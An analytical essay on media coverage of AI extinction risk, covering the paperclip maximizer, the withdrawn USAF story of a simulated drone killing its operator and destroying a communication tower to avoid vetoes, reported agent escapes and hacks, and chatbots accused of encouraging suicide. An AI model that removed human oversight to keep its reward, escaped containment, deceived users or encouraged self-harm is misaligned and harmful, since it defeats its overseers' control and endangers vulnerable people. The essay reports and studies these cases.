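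The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the paperclip thought experiment in 2003. In it, a very powerful AI has a single instruction, to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses all the resources it has and then looks for more, because more metal and energy always mean more paperclips. People might switch it off or want the metal for something else, so it has a reason to get them out of the way. Koebler wrote that the AI becomes "so consumed" with its task that it uses up the Earth, and he mentioned versions in which it grinds people into dust for the iron in their bodies. This makes it sound as if the machine goes mad, but in Bostrom's story it works correctly, following exactly an instruction that has no upper limit and leaves out everything else that people value.

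Language models complicate the example, since they are fairly good at working out what people mean. A forum user described an AI that "ends cancer" by killing all life on Earth, and asked an older GPT model four times whether it had satisfied the request. The user counted two of the answers as a technical yes. Another user then put the question to GPT-4 and had the model sort its own four answers into yes or no, and all four came out as no. This was a tiny, informal test, but it suggests that a modern agent is unlikely to kill everyone through a simple misreading. It doesn't settle whether the agent will act on its understanding. The first user imagined a system whose logs were full of warnings that this was not what anybody wanted, while some other part of the program checked only for progress towards the goal. (According to one member of Auto-GPT's Discord server, the most common thing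 people asked it to do on a first try was to make paperclips.)

### The drone that never flew

In June 2023 Motherboard thought it had found a real case of the by-product problem. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken in May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, and the society published a summary. Hamilton described training a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had to approve each strike. The operator sometimes refused, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

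The drone story probably spread because it has the same structure as Cohen's argument and the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose a drone finds ten sites worth ten points each, and the operator vetoes three. It scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator first. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to 50, which is worse than obeying. But the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower, because the designers haven't removed the reward for stopping the vetoes.

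The story also makes sense only if the drone could fire whenever it received no instruction. If it needed approval before firing, killing the operator or cutting the radio link would not have helped it. Someone would also have had to include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things the drone could attack. All of this is possible, but a reporter could have asked about it. Motherboard had contacted Hamilton's test wing and the Air Force's AI Accelerator, but it published before either replied.

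The text of Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* then changed three times in about eleven hours, and the article lists the changes at the bottom:

- **1 June, 8:37 pm:** Motherboard put quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline and added details to make clear that no actual person had died.
- **2 June, 12:55 am:** It changed the story and headline again, because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation.
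- **2 June, 7:30 am:** It reported a statement from the Royal Aeronautical Society in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The drone was a thought experiment from outside the military.

Dillard (2023), in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, set the first headline beside the final one, "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". By then the story had already spread widely. Channel 4 found that it had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and Insider and Fox News had run their own versions. On 6 June, Dillard could still find an Instagram post showing the original headline, without the quotation marks.

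Motherboard has some good excuses. The society's own summary, which Willison (2023) copied onto his blog that day, attributed this result to "one simulated test", and the speaker was a named officer whose job was testing AI. A defence reporter admitted in Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* that he would have run the story as Insider and Motherboard did. Motherboard also corrected itself quickly and openly. It was more willing to change this headline than it was in 2022, when it kept one saying that AI "will" eliminate humanity.

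However, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (Full Fact, 2023) noted that the experts who spoke to the BBC were "very sceptical" of Hamilton's account, so anyone who called a few experts could have heard doubts. Motherboard had spent the spring demanding better evidence from people who feared AI, but it seems to have relaxed that standard when the frightening claim was a colonel's description of an event rather than a theorist's argument. News reporters normally treat an official's account as a fact to report and a chain of reasoning as opinion. That habit served readers badly here, because the reasoning was the only part of Hamilton's story that held up.

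Hamilton insisted on that part even as he withdrew the rest, saying that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He may be right, but a thought experiment can't confirm a theory in the way that a simulation might have. The corrected article blurs this difference. It still compares the drone to the paperclip maximizer and to the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, although the drone story is now another hypothetical rather than an apparent observation. It also attributes the paper to "a researcher affiliated with Google Deepmind", nine months after DeepMind had complained about exactly that.

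The article also linked the drone to present-day harms. It mentioned a lawyer who had filed made-up cases from ChatGPT in a federal court, and a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, and called these "instances of AI going rogue". The suicide is a grave example of a product doing harm. But a chatbot that invents a court case is unreliable, while Hamilton's imaginary drone was dangerous because it was very good at its job.

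### Were the systems as limited as Motherboard thought?

Motherboard's reporters made three claims about what AI could do. In February 2023 Xiang described AGI as "not close to existing" and added that many people doubted it would ever exist. In March Gault called the most advanced AIs "stochastic parrots", a critical term implying that language models recombine text without understanding it, and wrote that they had "no independent 'mind' to speak of". In April Motherboard ended its second ChaosGPT article by calling the program a reminder of what language models "are actually capable of—writing".

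The last claim was the weakest even at the time. A language model only produces text, but search queries, code and instructions to a laboratory robot are all text, and Auto-GPT existed to turn that text into action. ChaosGPT had failed because its plans were bad. That same month, other researchers gave a GPT-4 agent web search, the ability to run code and a connection to an automated chemistry laboratory, and it synthesised chemicals on request. Gault had been more careful two weeks before, when he allowed in Vice's article on Yudkowsky that a model with enough plugins might already be able to carry out a scammer's task from start to finish, "including by manipulating humans". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and hacked five services, also by producing only text.

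Both ChaosGPT articles qualified their claims with "for now" and "currently". Those qualifiers were accurate, because an agent built on a public model could not do much in April 2023. But the closing remark about writing has no such qualifier. It describes language models in general, which encourages readers to conclude that later ones will be harmless for the same reason.

Later agents improved very fast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had reached 41.3%. These are whole projects that take many steps, the kind of work at which Auto-GPT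 usually failed.

The parrot claim has held up even worse, at least as a claim about ability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Claude didn't work alone, but the proof wasn't in any text it had learned from, because nobody had proved the conjecture before. If this is recombining text, then recombining text can produce major new mathematics, and calling a model a parrot no longer establishes a limit on what it can do.

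Gault's remark about minds is harder to test. A proof doesn't settle it, because someone can accept everything Claude has done and still hold that it understands nothing. But whether AI understands matters less to the question of extinction than he implied. A chess program needs no inner life to beat a grandmaster, and Cohen's six assumptions are about what the agent can work out and what it will do, not whether it has an inner life.

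Xiang was right that AGI didn't exist in February 2023 and that many people doubted it ever would. Some still did at least two years later, when AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* complained that companies presented AGI as the next step for language models "with little proof" of how large a step it was. Whether AGI was "not close" depends on what counts as close. A model that fails nearly three in five freelance projects probably doesn't qualify as AGI, even if it can help to settle the Riemann hypothesis. But a reader who took "not close" to mean several decades would have been badly misled, since AI made much of the progress needed in under four years.

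This doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right about extinction. Very roughly, the risk is the chance that someone builds an AI capable of wiping people out, multiplied by the chance that such an AI would do it. Suppose two people in 2023 both put the first number at 5%. One thinks a capable AI would almost certainly be harmless and puts the second number at 2%, for a total risk of 0.1%. The other puts it at 60%, for a total of 3%. If the progress since then persuades both of them to raise the first number to 90%, their totals become 1.8% and 54%. Both estimates are 18 times what they were, but one is still 30 times the other.

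The results of 2026 are mostly evidence about the first number. A proof in Lean shows that a model can search an enormous space of ideas when a computer reliably checks each step. It provides very little evidence about whether an agent would interfere with its own reward, which in Cohen's argument depends on such things as how the agent weighs the downsides of an experiment. It also doesn't show that an AI could defeat people trying to stop it, because there is no comparable way to check each step of that task.

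But Motherboard's case for not worrying was also mostly about the first number. Gault said the AI Yudkowsky feared was as far from existing systems as the bottom of the Grand Canyon is from the moon, and the ChaosGPT articles made the same point by citing follower counts. Neither he nor Koebler gave much reason to think a far more capable system would be safe, and in 2023 they perhaps didn't feel they needed to.

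## Does talk of extinction distract from present-day harms?

Several Motherboard articles also suggested that talk of extinction itself does damage, because it takes attention away from people whom AI systems are already hurting. This argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is. It appeared in the 2022 article on Cohen's paper and again in the coverage of the pause letter, but Motherboard put it most bluntly at the end of May 2023.

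On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Altman, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported more than 350 signatories.

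Motherboard headlined its report *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, and the headline went on to say that the executives were looking for the culprit. It's a good joke, but it only works if the executives have created a real danger, and the article treated the danger as hypothetical. The opening sentence also misreported the statement, claiming the signatories had warned that AI was as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war, when they had ranked priorities and given no probabilities. Luccioni told Motherboard it was misleading to put AI on a level with climate change and pandemics, which were already affecting millions of people. The statement mentions nuclear war rather than climate change, and nuclear war is also a risk that governments try to prevent before it happens.

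### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the distraction argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The public and politicians can attend to only so many problems, and have the will to act on fewer.
2. Talk of extinction takes up attention that present-day harms would otherwise get.
3. AI companies gain from this, because it makes their products look powerful and points regulators towards imaginary future systems.
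4. So the present-day harms go unaddressed.

Motherboard took the first step for granted. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argued for it on the grounds that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is true, but it doesn't follow that worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another. It could instead draw attention from something unrelated to AI, or make people more suspicious of AI in general.

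Motherboard asserted the second step in its own voice. The writer first reported that researchers "have pointed out" that the statement detracts from AI's real problems, which presents the claim as true, and later repeated it without attribution. The third step came mostly from critics. Luccioni called the statement "a misdirection of public attention" that suited the companies' business model, and Bender called it "a media stunt". The writer added that the signatories were the same people profiting from AI, which describes the executives better than the philosophers, legal scholars and pandemic scientists who also signed. On the fourth step, the writer said many of AI's problems "remain unaddressed" by the signatories but did not show that these problems would otherwise have received more attention.

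Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, made a different complaint, asking why a problem had to be an existential risk "in order to matter". Her question is fair whether or not attention is limited, because the head of a company who signs a statement about extinction is still accountable to anyone the company's product has harmed.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes a similar chain of reasoning and offers a simpler account of the link between hype and fear, in which ChatGPT brought interest and investment, which then made people worry about extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms. This charge is narrower than Motherboard's and easier to support.

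### The man who talked to Eliza

The day before Gault's article on Yudkowsky, Motherboard published a report on the kind of harm it thought deserved more attention. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) is about a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* (2023) confirms that Xiang wrote the report.

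The Belgian newspaper La Libre had broken the story in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), calling the man Pierre to protect his family. He was in his thirties and had become extremely anxious about climate change. As he withdrew from family and friends, he confided in Eliza. In chat logs his widow shared, the program told him that his wife and children were dead and that he and it would live together in paradise. He asked whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself. His widow believed that he would still be alive without the chatbot.

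Xiang also reported that the app described methods of suicide with very little prompting when Motherboard tried it. William Beauchamp, a co-founder of Chai, said the company had since added a feature that put a helpful message under unsafe conversations, and sent a picture of it working. Motherboard tested the app again and still got dangerous information, although this time the tester had explicitly asked for help with suicide. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, reporters at another newspaper, De Standaard, tested the chatbot by posing as a depressed person. It tried a few times to cheer them up before urging suicide.

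These tests are a good reason for a newsroom to prefer covering present-day harms. A reporter can download an app and test whether the company's fix works, but nobody can do that with Cohen's agent. The tests also make up for a weakness in the original story, since one family's account can't establish what caused a death. The database report says Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties, which Xiang left out. But whatever part the chatbot played in his death, Chai was offering five million users a product that would encourage a vulnerable person to die.

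Chai's other founder, Thomas Rianlan, told Motherboard that it would be wrong to blame the open-source model underneath the app, because Chai itself had worked to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging". This is close to what the AI safety community means by an alignment problem. Chai trained its program towards something the company could measure, and the result was terrible in a conversation where keeping the user engaged was the wrong thing to do. The program resembled Cohen's agent only in part, since it wasn't plotting anything and couldn't have resisted a shutdown. Both camps could still have used the example, but Xiang treated it mainly as a warning about people who form attachments to machines.

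Similar allegations have since reached the courts. In August 2025, 404 Media, the separate outlet that former Motherboard editors own, covered a complaint against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16. *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* reports their allegations that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note and urged him not to talk to adults about how he felt. The New York Times first reported the case.

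404 Media's 2026 *Tell Everyone* follows Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. On Valentine's Day 2024, he tested it by saying he loved it, and it answered "I appreciate you too." By 2025, after OpenAI had released a version that the company itself considered too sycophantic, the answer was "I love you too." Xiang had written in 2023 that OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to present itself as having emotions, unlike Chai's bots. If that was right, ChatGPT had since become more like Chai's bots.

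The number of cases has grown quickly. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. The next month a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI within two days. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, said one case concerned the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

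The states' complaints against OpenAI count somewhat against the distraction argument. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) show in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints combine suicide, delusions and bad medical advice with "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. The complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The harm described from rogue agents falls far short of extinction, but the attorneys general included the AI safety community's fear of losing control alongside the harms Motherboard put first.

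Xiang's warning was two years old when Adam Raine died, and companies had failed to act on it. But the distraction argument holds only if they or their regulators would have acted sooner had fewer people been talking about extinction.

### Looking for the missing attention

Motherboard offered no evidence for that claim, and for some time hardly anyone looked for any. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second step of the argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

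Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group that read none. One group saw only headlines about existential risk, another only headlines about immediate harms, and a third only headlines about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

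The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The P value measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a change at least that large, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested dozens of hypotheses. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Change | Scale | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 | 1 to 5 | below 0.01 |
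| | 3 | +0.25 | 1 to 5 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 | 1 to 5 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 | 1 to 10 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 1 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 | 1 to 10 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 1 to 10 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Crudely averaged, the two studies show a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

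The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise as no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. The AI safety community has been less careful. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

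The experiments count against the idea that ordinary readers forget about bias and job losses when they hear about extinction, but they are weak evidence of what governments and funders do. A person using a rating scale can call every problem serious, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through months of coverage.

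In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side looked for that second kind of evidence in funding and Twitter followers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. Its grants to the institute that Gebru founded rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Critics of extinction talk, including Bender and Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring's wave of coverage.

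The same analysis used Google searches to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in 14 other topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright seemed to fall by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by the same amount. The author admitted that the model probably left out other causes.

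The evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after the wave of extinction warnings and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing the other harms. That may be true, but we would also expect them to say this if talk of extinction were distracting from present-day harms.

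All of this covers less than a year, during which ChatGPT was raising interest in nearly everything to do with AI. Grants to AI ethics groups might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the figures mainly rule out a collapse.

Extinction doesn't seem to have dominated news coverage either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks reported by news outlets in 27 countries into six types. Existential risks came fifth, well behind societal and legal ones. Environmental risks came last, so Luccioni, who works on AI's effect on the climate, has some reason to feel ignored.

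Two more recent works lean the other way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. That claim is about institutions, so a survey of the public can't refute it, but so far it rests more on argument than on measurement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, whereas concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. They didn't test for distraction, but if they are right, campaigners who want the public to demand regulation may be wasting some of its attention by leading with extinction.

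### What the two camps disagree about

The two camps want many of the same policies. The pause letter asked for auditing and liability, and Luccioni wanted companies to disclose more about their models. A later article in TIME argued for independent audits because auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might in future catch a system that was escaping human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, also recommends liability, transparency and monitoring. The experts' top concerns, which came from both camps, were weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, concentrated power and false information.

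There is less agreement on the details. An auditor looking for bias needs to know how a system treats people once it is in use, while one looking for loss of control needs access to models that a company hasn't released. Liability also works much better for a death like Adam Raine's than for extinction, which would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. A government with a small budget for inspectors would still have to choose which of these risks to prioritize.

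How much attention extinction deserves depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and how soon. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May statement, argued that reckless or malicious people using AI would do serious damage long before any system went rogue. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and disputes each step from self-improving AI to superintelligence to human extinction. These arguments are relevant because if extinction is practically impossible, even a little attention to it is too much. The experts in the 2026 survey were more worried. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, though they counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and extinction would be thousands of times worse than either.

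*Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in *Nature* that had told people to stop talking about doomsday. It argues that a big enough catastrophe deserves serious attention even if its probability is small. The value of future people matters here only if that probability is tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is an expected loss of eight million people now alive. At one in ten million, the expected loss is 800, and only someone who gives great weight to future generations would put that ahead of the harm chatbots and police algorithms are doing now.

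The last disagreement is about whether to believe the companies. Motherboard noted that a week before Altman signed the May statement, he had said OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the EU's planned AI law. Bender was not surprised that such companies wanted to change the subject. In Scientific American, she and Alex Hanna later called the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House "toothless" and accused the companies' labs of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

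That suspicion is fair when an executive asks for protection from a future danger while fighting a law about current products. It applies less easily to Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak about the risks, or to Bengio, a university professor. Marketing also can't explain where the idea came from, since Yudkowsky had been warning about AI long before OpenAI existed.

Many people in the AI safety community distrust the companies too, usually because they think the companies don't take their own warnings seriously enough. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general now make both complaints, accusing OpenAI of manipulating users to keep them engaged and of breaking a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.
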